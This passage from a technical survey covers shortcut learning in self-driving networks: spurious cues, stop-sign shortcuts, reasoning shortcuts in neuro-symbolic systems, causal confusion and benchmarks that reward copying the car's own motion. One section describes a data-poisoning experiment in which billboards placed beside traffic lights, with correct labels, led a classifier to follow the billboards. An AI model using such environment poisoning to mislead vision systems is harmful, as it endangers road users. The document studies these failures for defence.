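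Networks sometimes learn a shortcut that is no easier to learn than the intended feature. According to Steinmann and colleagues, this can depend on the nature of the dataset and the task, and a shortcut is also more likely when the relevant feature is noisier than the spurious one. Stop signs may well meet this noise condition, because from a distance a camera can pick up a patch of red before it can show clearly which way the sign is turned. A network could then come to rely on the sign's presence rather than its direction, even if both were equally easy to learn.

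*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* reports that networks in the digit experiment do use the photographs when the most important features are selected differently, so the experiment is less discouraging than it first appears.

### A traffic-light classifier and its billboards

In *Bait and Switch* (2020), Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues showed that a network for a driving task could learn a cue unrelated to the task. They were studying a security problem, namely whether an outsider could mislead a car's vision system by altering the streets where it learns, without tampering with the images or labels. All the experiments took place in a driving simulator.

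The network classified traffic lights as red, yellow or green. Its accuracy was 99.57 per cent in the simulated town where it first trained, but 65.51 per cent in a second town. Patel and colleagues therefore trained it further on the second town's 37 lights. When they used ordinary images, its accuracy there rose to 98.25 per cent, even though the test images included billboards.

They then repeated the further training with electronic billboards beside some of the lights. Each billboard showed one of three animals, depending on the colour of the light. The labels remained correct, so an audit would have found nothing wrong with them. For the test, they changed which animal went with which colour.

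| Lights with billboards during training | Accuracy at those lights after the switch |
|---|---|
| 3 of 37 | 77% |
| 5 of 37 | 69% |
| 9 of 37 | 64% |
| 18 of 37 | 62% |
| 37 of 37 | 33.89% |

A classifier that used only the billboards would have scored zero in this test, because every animal now appeared with a colour it had not accompanied in training. So even with billboards at every light, the network still made some use of the lights. It had learned to combine the two, and the billboards often outweighed the lights.

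The result for three billboards is more informative about ordinary driving data. The other 34 lights had no billboard, so the network had to learn to read the lights themselves. It still made errors on 23 per cent of the images from the three lights with billboards. Scenes without the cue can teach a network the right feature, but only a conflict case teaches it to ignore the cue when it appears. In the junction example, the 8,000 scenes with no sign likewise don't help the network learn which road a visible sign faces.

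The effect carried over to billboards at other junctions, though it was weaker when training included few billboards. Accuracy there was 85 per cent after training with three billboards and 63 per cent after training with 18. Reliance on the billboards was also greater when the further training could change more of the network. With 18 billboards, accuracy at those lights was 73.66 per cent when only the last layers, about a fifth of the parameters, could change, and 62.41 per cent when all the parameters could.

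The experiment shows that a network can learn a spurious cue even when the labels are correct. It is weaker evidence of how often this happens by accident, because someone chose the pictures to change exactly when the lights did, and few things on a real street do that. A billboard is an incidental cue, unlike a stop sign, which is part of the rule.

### Measurements with stop signs

Several studies show that driving models respond to stop signs. *TrafficSignBench* (2026) removed the signs' identity from a trained planner's input in 580 pairs of simulated drives, and the planner's compliance with the signs fell from 90.3 to 28.9 per cent. The planner clearly depended on the signs, but a planner that applied the intended rule perfectly would too.

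Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, used an image editor to add stop signs to 46 real camera scenes and left the car's recorded motion and route unchanged. The planned path became shorter in some of their examples but hardly changed in another, even though the sign there was clear. They did not test whether the added sign would have governed the car, so a shorter path could be either the right response or the shortcut. In the simulated model studied in *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024), stop signs had more influence at intersections, which also fits both explanations.

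The form of the cue may also affect how well a model obeys it. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that its model did better than an earlier one on stop-sign violations in one set of simulated routes and worse in another. The paper attributes the reversal to the routes, since one set mostly had STOP painted on the road instead of upright signs.

Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*. They rebuilt real intersections as editable three-dimensional scenes, some with the stop sign and stop line on the car's own road and others with them on the cross street, where the car should have carried on. They used two policies, AutoVLA and ReCogDrive, built on general vision-language models with about three and two billion parameters respectively. They gave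 each policy four rounds of further training on generated scenes of both kinds, mixed with other driving data, and then examined the paths it planned at intersections it had not trained on.

| Policy | Stage | Stopped before the line at its own sign | Braked unnecessarily when the sign was on the cross street |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | Before | 10.0% | 6.4% |
| AutoVLA | After | 89.7% | 3.6% |
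| ReCogDrive | Before | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ReCogDrive | After | 66.7% | 0.0% |

Unnecessary braking fell in AutoVLA and stayed at zero in ReCogDrive. It should have risen along with correct stopping if the policies had learned to stop for any visible sign. ReCogDrive's first zero means little, because at that point the policy never stopped before the line at the sign that applied to it either, but the second is informative. These results are a counterexample to the idea that large networks inevitably settle for the simplest cue.

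Luo and colleagues don't show that a large model would learn from ordinary driving data which stop signs apply to its own road. About a third of the generated stop-sign events had the sign on the cross street, whereas in the invented dataset only 40 of 1,940 visible signs, or 2 per cent, applied to another road. They also rejected any version of a policy whose unnecessary braking on a separate set of scenes rose more than five percentage points above its starting value, so the selection worked against the shortcut.

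The test also uses only five intersections to measure unnecessary braking and two to measure correct stopping. The stop line moved to the cross street with the sign, so a policy could have passed by checking for a line across its own lane. A sign for the cross street is nearly edge-on to the car at a right-angled crossing, so it is less likely to mislead a policy than one at a slanting junction. The test did not include the same intersections without the sign, so AutoVLA's original 6.4 per cent cannot be attributed to the sign. The policy may have been slowing for the intersection.

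In the same paper, Luo and colleagues tested what happens when the conflict cases are missing, though their experiment concerns pedestrians. They trained ReCogDrive on scenes in which a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle, along with control scenes that had the parked vehicle but no pedestrian. When they left out the control scenes, the share of plans that avoided a collision rose from 75.1 to 94.4 per cent. But when no pedestrian appeared, the policy planned to cover only 22.4 per cent of the expert driver's distance, down from 66.9 per cent. It also became less likely to brake harder when a pedestrian did appear. They conclude that the policy was braking indiscriminately. A developer who looked only at the collision figure would have chosen this policy over the better one trained with the control scenes.

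## Correct actions from wrong concepts

One way to keep a driving policy from learning the wrong rule is to write the rule by hand and leave only the recognition of objects to training. Researchers call such systems neuro-symbolic, because a neural network reports which concepts are present in the image and a fixed logical rule derives the action from them. For BDD-OIA, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, write the stopping rule as

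red light or stop sign or obstacle ⇒ stop

with a further rule that a car that has to stop must not also move forward.

The written rule guarantees that the action follows from the reported concepts, but those concepts can be wrong. A *reasoning shortcut* is a correct action derived by applying a stated rule to wrongly recognised concepts. It can produce the right action in every scene as long as the rule stays the same, whereas the stop-sign shortcut produces a wrong action in any conflict case.

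### How the rule enters training

Developers usually train these systems on action labels alone, because tagging every concept in every image is expensive. The network therefore has to learn what "red light" looks like from examples marked only "stop" or "go".

DeepProbLog, a system that appears in most of the experiments below, does this with probabilities. The network assigns a probability to each combination of concepts *c*, and the rule turns these into a probability for the action:

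P(stop | image) = the sum of P(*c* | image) over all combinations *c* that imply "stop"

The rule has no adjustable parameters, so training can only change the network. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026), an overview of the field, gives an example in which the network assigns a probability of 0.9 to a red light and 0.2 to a pedestrian. If the car must stop when either is present, the probability of "stop" is 1 − (0.1 × 0.8), or 0.92. When "stop" is the correct label, the loss is −ln 0.92, or 0.083 nats. A second network that assigns 0.2 to the red light and 0.9 to the pedestrian has the same loss. If the image shows a red light and an empty road, the second network is wrong about both concepts, but training on the action label does not favour the first network over it.

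"Stop" labels are especially uninformative about concepts. The overview considers a rule with three concepts (green light, red light and pedestrian), which can combine in eight ways. The car may go only when there is a green light, no red light and no pedestrian, so a "go" label settles all three concepts. A "stop" label is compatible with the other seven combinations. The overview also cites a 2024 theorem by Yang and colleagues that, under rules with this kind of ambiguity, a flexible enough network can have zero loss on the actions and an arbitrarily large loss on the concepts.

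### When the concepts are used again

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gives the best-known example. A car is trained with the rule that it must stop for pedestrians and red lights, but its network classifies pedestrians as red lights. Its actions are still correct, even on a training set that contains every combination of the two. Engineers then install the same network in an autonomous ambulance and add a rule that it can ignore red lights in an emergency. During an emergency, the ambulance classifies a pedestrian as a red light and doesn't stop.

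In this hypothetical example, nobody made a mistake in the new rule, and no test of the original car's actions could have revealed the fault.

The 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues describes what could happen if developers further train the network that confuses pedestrians with red lights. The new task adds the concept "stop sign" and the rule that a stop sign means stop. The network may then learn to treat stop signs and red lights as the same thing, since both lead to the same action. If a later rule let the car set off from a stop sign but not from a red light, the network would then supply the wrong concept to that rule.

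Wrong concepts can also make the system's explanations wrong. If the network recognises a pedestrian as a red light, the system gives "red light" as its reason for stopping on a street that has no traffic lights. Wrong concepts also weaken formal verification, in which engineers try to prove that a system always has some property, such as stopping for pedestrians. The proof applies only when the network reports "pedestrian", so it doesn't cover a pedestrian whom the network reports as something else.

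According to the overview, reasoning shortcuts are harmless if the developer wants only accurate actions that comply with the stated rule. This is a fair reason to worry less, but it holds only while the rule and the mix of scenes stay the same.

These examples assume that the written rule is correct, but the rule for stop signs may not be. At the slanting junction, if a network correctly assigns probability 0.98 to the side road's stop sign, the rule "stop sign ⇒ stop" leaves only 0.02 for "go". If the action label is "go", the loss is 3.9 nats, and training pushes the network to stop reporting a clearly visible sign. The network might learn to report "stop sign" only for signs that control the car's own road, which would make the car drive well but leave the concept with a slightly misleading name. It might also memorise the junction. The written rule doesn't specify which road a sign controls,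 so the network has to learn that from the action labels, with the same difficulties as a network that has no written rule.

### Counting the solutions

In their 2023 paper, Marconato and colleagues give a formula for how many ways a network can misread the concepts without getting any training label wrong. Let *g* be the true combination of concepts in a scene. Let α be a map that gives, for each true combination, the combination the network reports, and let β be the written rule, which gives the action for any combination. Then

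number of solutions = the number of maps α for which β(α(*g*)) = β(*g*) for every *g* in the training data

The correct map, which leaves every combination of concepts unchanged, always satisfies the condition. Every other map that satisfies it is a reasoning shortcut. The formula assumes that the image determines which concepts are present and that the rule gives exactly one action for each combination.

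One example is the rule "stop if and only if there is a sign or a pedestrian", where "sign" means a sign that requires a stop. A scene can contain a sign, a pedestrian, both or neither.

| True scene | Correct action | Reports that keep the action correct | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Go | Neither | 1 |
| Sign only | Stop | Sign only, pedestrian only, or both | 3 |
| Pedestrian only | Stop | Sign only, pedestrian only, or both | 3 |
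| Sign and pedestrian | Stop | Sign only, pedestrian only, or both | 3 |

If all four scene types appear in the training data, 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 maps from scenes to concepts keep every label correct, and 26 of them are shortcuts. One swaps signs and pedestrians. Another maps all three stopping scenes to a sign with no pedestrian. Adding more scenes of the same four types would not rule out any of these maps.

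Only the correct map remains if the network recognises each concept separately, so that its output for signs depends only on whether there is a sign, and its output for pedestrians only on whether there is a pedestrian. The scene with neither object then requires each output to be blank whenever its object is absent. In the scene with only a sign, the pedestrian output is therefore blank, so the sign output must be positive to produce "stop". The same reasoning applies to the scene with only a pedestrian.

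Now suppose that pedestrians appear in the training data only beside signs. With no scene containing only a pedestrian, the network can also fit the data with a second map, which recognises signs correctly and ignores pedestrians. This map gets every training label right because every scene labelled "stop" contains a sign. On a street with a pedestrian and no sign, it reports neither, so this time the car wrongly drives on, even though the rule hasn't changed. If signs appear only beside pedestrians, the second map ignores signs instead.

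Marconato and colleagues found both effects in experiments with handwritten digits. They trained three kinds of neuro-symbolic system to add two digits, using every possible pair but labelling only the sums, and kept the runs that fitted the labels almost perfectly. Between 83 and 100 per cent of these runs, depending on the system, had learned the wrong digits. No runs did so when the system had to read each digit separately. But separate reading was not enough to prevent this when the training data contained only 16 of the 100 possible pairs. In that setting, one system scored 99.3 out of 100 on the sums and 0.2 on the digits.

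Separate recognition is much easier for digits than for street scenes. A program can cut an image of two digits in half and run the same network on each half. A dashcam frame has no such division, so a developer who trains one network for signs and another for pedestrians must give both the whole frame. The sign network could then learn to detect pedestrians and the pedestrian network to detect signs, which is a second solution in the example with all four combinations.

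Other changes remove only some of the shortcuts. Suppose the data also include an ambulance that may pass the sign but must stop for pedestrians, so the same network has to give the right action under two rules. With all four combinations present, this cuts the 27 maps to four, which can still be wrong about the sign when a pedestrian is present. If annotators instead tag the sign in every scene, four maps also remain, but these can be wrong about pedestrians when a sign is present. A third method trains the system to reconstruct the image from its concepts, so different combinations need different reports. This leaves six maps, including the swap.

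Bortolotti and colleagues provide a program, countrss, that counts such solutions before anyone trains a model. It covers a narrower class of maps, in which each reported concept depends on one true concept, though possibly the wrong one. For a rule that requires three conditions at once, it finds six solutions when the data contain every combination of conditions. A single training example leaves 48 or 336, depending on its label. A rule with three alternative reasons for stopping is the same rule with the conditions and the outcome negated, so it has the same counts. A single "go" scene leaves 48 solutions, and a single "stop" scene leaves 336. The program works on every task in their collection except BDD-OIA, so it cannot count solutions for the real street scenes.

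### Results on BDD-OIA

Only an experiment can show whether a network makes the errors that the formula allows. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA with and without the annotators' concept labels. The results are now dated, and they describe small research systems rather than deployed driving policies.

They scored both actions and concepts by F1, as Xu and colleagues did, but on a scale from 0 to 100. With precision for the share of reported tags that are correct and recall for the share of true tags found, the formula is

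F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a network predicts a traffic sign in 50 scenes, 30 of them correctly, and annotators tagged a sign in 60 scenes, its precision is 60 per cent, its recall is 50 per cent and its F1 is 54.5. A network that predicted signs everywhere would have low precision, and one that predicted only the most obvious signs would have low recall, so neither would score well. The scores below are averages over the four actions and the 21 concepts.

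| System | Actions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, action labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| The same, with an entropy term | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| DeepProbLog, action and concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Network trained on concept labels only, with the rule added afterwards | 64.8 | 60.3 |
| Earlier network by Sawada and Nakamura, without a written rule | 70.8 | 62.1 |

With action labels only, DeepProbLog chose actions about as well as any system in the table, but it based them on much less accurate concepts. For some actions, it predicted the same combination of concepts whatever the true combination was. Over ten training runs, the standard deviation was 6.2 points for its concept score and 0.1 for its action score. This is what one would expect if many sets of concepts fit the labels equally well and each run learns a different one. The entropy term, which rewards the network for using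 a wider range of concepts, helped somewhat without any extra labels.

Training with concept labels raised the concept score by 21.1 points and lowered the action score by 3.2. A correct rule applied to correct concepts should give correct actions, so the labels and the rule are probably inconsistent. Marconato and colleagues report that in many scenes where the car may turn left, annotators left blank the concepts that the rule needs to allow a left turn. A network that reproduces those blanks gets the action wrong, while a network trained without concept labels can output whatever concepts make the rule produce the right action.

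The tags record only the reasons for an action, so a network can lose points on the concept score for reporting a plainly visible pedestrian who was not a reason for the action. Even with concept labels, the score was only 60.5, so the gap between 39.4 and 60.5 is better evidence of a reasoning shortcut than the gap between 39.4 and 100.

Sawada and Nakamura's network did well on both scores, so a network can learn good concepts without losing accuracy. It learned unnamed concepts in addition to the 21 named ones and combined them all in a learned layer. The unnamed concepts may have captured information missing from the tags. They also make the network's decisions harder to explain, and because it has no written rule, its compliance isn't guaranteed.

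The rule in the collection by Bortolotti and colleagues refers to "stop sign", but it is based on the broader tag "traffic sign". A network that matched this tag perfectly would therefore predict "stop sign" at some junctions that have only a give-way sign.

### Learning concepts from a few examples

If concept labels help but cost too much, a developer might label a few images carefully and give the rest only action labels. Andolfi and Giunchiglia tried this with prototypes. Their network turns each image into a list of numbers, treated as a point in space. The prototype of a concept is the average position of the labelled images that show it. For a new image, the probability of each concept falls as the squared distance between the image and that concept's prototype grows. As training adjusts the network to satisfy the written rule, each concept stays tied to its labelled images.

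On handwritten digits this worked extremely well. With one labelled image per digit and a training set in which only some pairs appeared, DeepProbLog's concept F1 rose from 0.04 to 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1. For BDD-OIA, Andolfi and Giunchiglia annotated 126 images with all 21 concepts. They measured F1 and concept collapse, a quantity defined by Bortolotti and colleagues:

concept collapse = 1 − (number of combinations the network reports / number of possible combinations)

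In practice, the second number counts only the combinations that occur in the test data.

| System on BDD-OIA | Concept collapse | Concept F1 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.82 ± 0.06 | 0.08 ± 0.13 |
| DeepProbLog, first trained on the 126 images | 0.85 ± 0.04 | 0.05 ± 0.13 |
| DeepProbLog with prototypes | 0.35 ± 0.11 | 0.16 ± 0.15 |

Collapse fell by more than half, which shows that the network was drawing many more distinctions between scenes, but most of these still did not match the annotators' distinctions. The F1 score doubled but remained very low, and the spreads are so wide that the size of the gain is uncertain.

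The example with signs and pedestrians shows that a network can do well on one measure and badly on the other. A network that reports only "neither" and "sign" uses two of the four possible combinations, so its collapse is 0.5. A network that swaps signs and pedestrians uses all four, so its collapse is zero, but it misnames the object in every scene that contains only one of them. Low collapse is therefore necessary but not sufficient for good concepts.

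Prototypes probably work less well on street scenes because a frame usually shows many things at once. The average of several frames tagged "traffic sign" also contains whatever else those frames have in common. The method's theory assumes that images with the same concept lie closest to the same prototype, which is far easier to satisfy with isolated digits. The prototypes did keep the concepts stable as Andolfi and Giunchiglia added images without concept labels, whereas those of an ordinary DeepProbLog model became worse.

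These F1 figures should be compared only with others from the same paper, not with those from 2023. For DeepProbLog without concept labels, the 2023 paper gives a concept F1 of 39.4 out of 100, while Andolfi and Giunchiglia give 0.08 out of 1, or 8 out of 100. The system and dataset have the same names, so the difference must come from how the two teams trained or scored the models. For instance, when most tags are rare, giving credit for tags correctly left blank can change the score a lot.

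### Changing the rule in a synthetic city

BDD-OIA can't be used to test the ambulance problem because its scenes and labels are fixed. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore made a synthetic counterpart, SDD-OIA, as part of their rsbench task collection. It has the same actions and concepts, but a program generates the scenes. The program chooses an action, then chooses a set of concepts that leads to it under the rule, and then renders a three-dimensional street that shows those concepts. The true concepts are known exactly and don't depend on an annotator's opinion.

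Bortolotti and colleagues trained five kinds of model on the ordinary rule, then tested their actions under an emergency rule that lets the vehicle cross red lights. Two of them, DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks, use a written rule. DeepProbLog works with probabilities, while Logic Tensor Networks use degrees of truth between 0 and 1. The third, a concept bottleneck model, predicts named concepts and learns how to combine them. It needs some concept labels and received them for about 700 scenes. The other two models predict actions directly, one of them from the features of CLIP, a network pretrained on images and captions.

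| Model | Concept F1 | Action F1, ordinary rule | Action F1, emergency rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Concept bottleneck | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Plain network | 0.44 | 0.93 | 0.47 |
| Network using CLIP | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

Both systems with a written rule lost accuracy when the rule changed, DeepProbLog by 18 points and Logic Tensor Networks by 10. We would expect this from the ambulance example. But the scores don't show how many of the new errors involved a pedestrian recognised as a red light, and other confusions could have contributed.

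Concept quality also does not predict which model does best under the emergency rule. The concept bottleneck had the best concepts but the worst score, mainly because it already chose actions poorly. Bortolotti and colleagues attribute this to its last layer, which is too simple for the rule. The network using CLIP had the lowest concept score but the best result. Its concept score is hard to interpret, though, because the researchers had to extract the concepts from its internal activity after training, which can itself introduce errors. The comparison supports the claim that a changed rule exposes faults hidden by the original test, but it is weaker evidence that better concepts alone would repair them.

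### Models that report doubt about their concepts

Ordinary neuro-symbolic systems tend to be highly confident about concepts they may be confusing, which makes their reasoning shortcuts more dangerous. In *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024), DeepProbLog scored 72 on actions and 34 on concepts in BDD-OIA, yet it was highly confident about the concepts.

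BEARS replaces the single network that recognises concepts with a group of networks. It trains them one at a time, rewarding each for accurate actions and for concept predictions that differ from those of the group. Suppose one network labels both pedestrians and red lights as "red light", while another labels both as "pedestrian". Each is confident in both cases but wrong in one. Averaging their predictions gives each concept a probability of one half.

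Under the ordinary rule, both networks imply "stop", so the action remains certain. Under the ambulance rule, when a pedestrian is in the road, one network implies "go" and the other "stop". An engineer could make the ambulance stop or hand over control when the networks disagree, a warning that a single confident network would not provide.

Marconato and colleagues measured the effect with expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A network that is 90 per cent confident in reports that are right 40 per cent of the time has a gap of 0.5. On BDD-OIA, BEARS reduced the error from 0.84 to 0.58 for all concepts together, and from 0.75 to 0.14 for the concepts relevant to going forward and stopping. Another method, which represents each concept as a probability distribution, achieved 0.68 and 0.26, so some of the improvement did not require BEARS.

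A model could also look cautious by giving everything low confidence. In a digit experiment where the data settled the meaning of only the digit 0, BEARS appropriately remained confident about 0 and was uncertain about the other digits. But it is designed for cases where several readings of the concepts fit the labels. If every network in the group treats any visible stop sign as a reason to stop, they will agree at the slanting junction, and the system will give the wrong answer with high confidence.

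Better uncertainty estimates can also help annotators choose what to label. In a task with coloured shapes, Marconato and colleagues requested labels for the objects with the most uncertain predictions. With BEARS, concept accuracy passed 90 per cent after 50 requests. It levelled off at about 75 per cent when objects were chosen at random or by an ordinary model's confidence. However, the computing time for BEARS grows in proportion to the number of networks, and the experiments used between five and ten.

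### The cost of concept labels

The most dependable remedy is to label every concept in every training scene. The BDD-OIA training images would need 16,082 × 21, or about 338,000, yes-or-no decisions, compared with 2,646 for the 126 images in the prototype experiment. The overview by Marconato and colleagues, which first appeared in 2025 and was revised in August 2026, still lists finding effective remedies that don't need extensive annotation as an open problem. The methods that need fewer labels all have some other requirement, such as a second task that uses the same concepts, or a scene that divides neatly into parts.

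Stop signs would require even more annotation work, because annotators would also have to fill in the fields that BDD-OIA lacks. For example, to record whether the car has already stopped, they would have to watch the preceding seconds of video, which takes longer than ticking a box for an object in a single frame.

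## Speed, past motion and location as cues

In imitation learning, the input often includes the car's speed and recent path as well as the camera image. The speed and path partly reveal the driver's action, which the policy is trained to predict. A car that is braking for a stop sign has already lost some speed, so a policy can predict "keep braking" from the speed without detecting the sign.

In an invented one-minute recording with 300 frames, at five frames a second, the driver starts braking for a stop sign once and sets off again once. A policy that repeats the driver's previous action is wrong only in the two frames where the action changes, so its accuracy is 99.3 per cent. When the same policy controls a car, it repeats its own previous action instead. It starts out cruising, so it never brakes and drives through the junction.

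This is an extreme case of *causal confusion*, in which an imitating policy mistakes something correlated with the expert's action for its cause.

### The brake light on the dashboard

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example, a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. One network trains on images of the windscreen and dashboard, and an identical one on the same images with the dashboard masked. Both fit the recordings closely. On the road, the network trained without the dashboard drives well. The other fails to brake when it should, because it has learned to brake only when the light is on, and the light comes on only after the car brakes.

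The mistake amounts to confusing two probabilities:

P(driver brakes | light is on) and P(driver brakes | do(light is on))

The expression on the left is the probability that the driver was braking when the light was on, which is close to 1. The one on the right, with "do", is the probability that the driver would brake if somebody switched the light on by hand. The light doesn't influence the driver, so this is the driver's usual rate of braking. Ordinary training estimates the probability on the left, but controlling the car requires the one on the right, because the policy's own actions now affect the light.

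Testing on held-out recordings doesn't reveal the fault, because the light and the braking coincide there too. A sign of the fault is that extra information improves a policy's predictions but makes its driving worse. De Haan and colleagues produced this effect in two simple control problems and three Atari video games by adding the previous action to the input. In the games, the action appeared as a number in the corner of the screen. In Pong, the policy with the number predicted the expert's moves better than the policy without it, but scored lower when it played.

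They also cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A policy that received the car's past positions predicted held-out recordings better than one that did not, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834 against 0.989. When driving, however, it went about half as far and had about twice as many collisions and interventions. The collision counts varied a great deal, but the policy with past positions did worse on every driving measure.

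### Testing candidate causes

As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues propose trying out different sets of causes. Each of the input's *n* features may or may not influence the expert, which gives 2ⁿ possible sets. They train a single network to cover all of these sets by blanking out a random selection of features for each example and indicating in its input which ones remain. This in effect produces a large family of policies, each relying on different features.

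They then run policies from this family and record each run's total reward. A regression estimates how much including each feature raises the reward, and later runs include the helpful features more often. In the brake-light example, policies that used the light would fail to stop and would get less reward, so the method would discard the light. Alternatively, an expert can say what to do in the situations where the policies disagree most.

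In the two control problems, trying out policies identified the true causes after only tens of runs, and the resulting policy performed almost as well as one that had never received the extra information. In Pong and one of the other games, it performed just as well. Asking the expert helped in the control problems but not in the games.

The method is harder to apply to driving. Testing candidate policies means letting bad ones drive, so it would have to happen in a simulator. The method also works best when each feature represents one thing, so a camera image first has to pass through a network that separates its contents. With 30 features, there are already about a billion possible sets of features. De Haan and colleagues avoid testing each set by assuming that the features' contributions can be added together. They acknowledge that they tested the remedy only in fairly simple synthetic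 settings. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes an earlier causal-learning method as too resource-intensive for driving, and uses only two causal variables to train its own policy.

Even a perfect version of the method would keep the stop-sign shortcut, because a stop sign is a real cause of stopping.

### Failing to restart, and failing to stop

Causal confusion can also keep a stopped car from restarting. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, trained policies to imitate an automated expert in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The policies received a single image, the car's speed and a navigation command. Speed was included because a policy without it cannot learn when to accelerate or brake to reach a given speed. But a car waiting at a red light nearly always remains still in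 the next frame, so low speed is correlated with no acceleration in the recordings. The policies stopped too often and had difficulty restarting.

Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem, and *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) treats it as a special case of causal confusion. Codevilla's team counted a failed run as an inertia failure if the car stood still without using the throttle for at least eight seconds before time ran out. These failures became more common as the training data grew from 2 to 100 hours, and most of the best driving results came from 10 hours. The team attributes this to the variety of the recordings growing too slowly compared with the most common behaviour.

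One remedy is to make the network predict the car's speed from the image as well as receive it as an input. This encourages the network to find visual features related to speed, such as free space ahead or the state of a traffic light. In a new town with new weather, successful runs rose from 66 to 90 per cent on empty streets, from 54 to 56 per cent in regular traffic and from 13 to 24 per cent in dense traffic. Some policies still got stuck.

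The inertia problem would keep a car waiting at a stop sign after it was free to go. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, describe how motion cues could cause the opposite failure. Their network, developed at Google Brain and the self-driving company Waymo, received a top-down drawing of the road, including its stop signs, and a trail of the car's positions over the previous eight seconds. They warn that such a network may learn to stop for a stop sign only if the trail shows the car already slowing down, and would then never stop for one when driving by itself.

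They therefore erased the trail of past positions from half of the training examples and left only the current position, which forces the network to find another explanation for the driver's next move. The trained networks stopped properly in simple simulated scenes with stop signs. But every version in the comparison had this treatment, so a failure to stop without it is plausible but was not measured. A similar treatment helped in three of the five tasks that de Haan and colleagues tried, though less than testing the causes did.

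### Planners without cameras

These early experiments used small networks, but motion cues also affected the benchmarks later used to compare much larger ones. An open-loop test scores a plan against a recording, while in a closed-loop test the policy's actions change the input it receives next. The two tests can rank policies in opposite orders. Bansal and colleagues found that their simplest imitator had a smaller open-loop error than their full model, even though the full model drove far better in closed loop.

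For some years, researchers commonly tested planners in open loop on the nuScenes dataset, and one of the main scores was L2 error, the straight-line distance between the planned and recorded positions. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023), from Baidu, introduced a small network that received the car's speed and past path but no camera images. Its average L2 error was about 20 per cent lower than that of planners with cameras, although those planners did better on collisions. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Li, Yu and colleagues found that a planner could do well even without the past path, using only *ego status*, meaning the car's own speed, acceleration and navigation command.

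Li and colleagues attribute this to simple scenes and to scores that measure only part of good planning. About three quarters of nuScenes is straight driving, where the current speed gives a good estimate of where the car will be three seconds later. *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark with more varied driving, supports the point about simple scenes. The Baidu planner had the highest open-loop error of the five planners tested there and also drove worst in closed loop.

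The benchmark *NAVSIM* (2024) removed the easy scenes. A planner produces a four-second path, and a simulator follows it while other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score has the form

score = no at-fault collision × staying on the drivable area × weighted average of time to collision, progress and comfort

The filter removed scenes with serious annotation errors and any scene in which a car that kept its speed and heading would score above 80 per cent. This cut the average score for keeping a constant speed and heading from 79 to 22 per cent, while the human driver's score rose from 91 to 95 per cent.

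This filter works against policies that continue the car's current motion. But it keeps scenes in which the human driver had already begun to brake, because a car that kept its speed would do badly there. In those scenes, the ego status given to the planner includes the deceleration.

### Driving from memory

In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) tested how well a planner could do on NAVSIM without any view of the current traffic. They began with DrivoR, a planner that converts camera images into compact lists of numbers, proposes several paths and chooses the one it scores highest. They stored the lists from the training drives with the car's position and heading.

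For the test, the researchers removed the camera input and supplied up to ten stored views from within 20 metres of the car, each from a different drive. Most were recorded several weeks before or after the test scene. Stored views can show the shape of the road, a crossing or how busy a place tends to be, but not whether a light is red now or who is on the crossing. An added filter reduced the remaining traces of vehicles and pedestrians from those drives. The researchers then trained the planner further on the stored views.

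| Input on NAVSIMv1 | No at-fault collision | On drivable area | Progress | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ego status, simple network | 93.1 | 78.3 | 63.2 | 66.4 |
| Ego status, DrivoR without cameras | 96.1 | 85.6 | 62.8 | 72.9 |
| Ego status and detailed map | 97.9 | 96.3 | 79.2 | 86.6 |
| Ego status and memory | 98.3 | 98.5 | 86.0 | 91.1 |
| Ego status and cameras | 99.0 | 98.9 | 90.0 | 93.7 |

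Memory recovered 18.2 of the 20.8 points that DrivoR lost without its cameras. A single stored view was enough to score 89.8. The full version narrowly beat the 90.8 scored by ReCogDrive, a camera-based policy from the earlier experiment with stop signs on cross streets.

The planner sometimes stopped at red lights that it could not detect. Löwens and colleagues inspected scenes in which it stopped at a red light or before a crosswalk, and found that in most of them the car was already braking when the test began. The ego status showed that the car was braking, the memory showed a crosswalk ahead, and the planner continued the stop. It also drove slowly where traffic was usually dense, which avoids many conflicts within four seconds with only some loss of progress.

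NAVSIMv2 adds traffic that reacts to the car and a second stage that starts from artificial views. The pattern was the same, with scores of 28.3 without cameras, 45.0 with memory and 46.7 with cameras. In the 98 scenes with a red light on the route, the scores were 49.9 with memory and 50.3 with cameras.

### Longer drives and unfamiliar cities

Memory was much less useful on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark of 220 routes in CARLA. Every route begins with the car standing still, so the initial ego status cannot be used to predict a coming manoeuvre.

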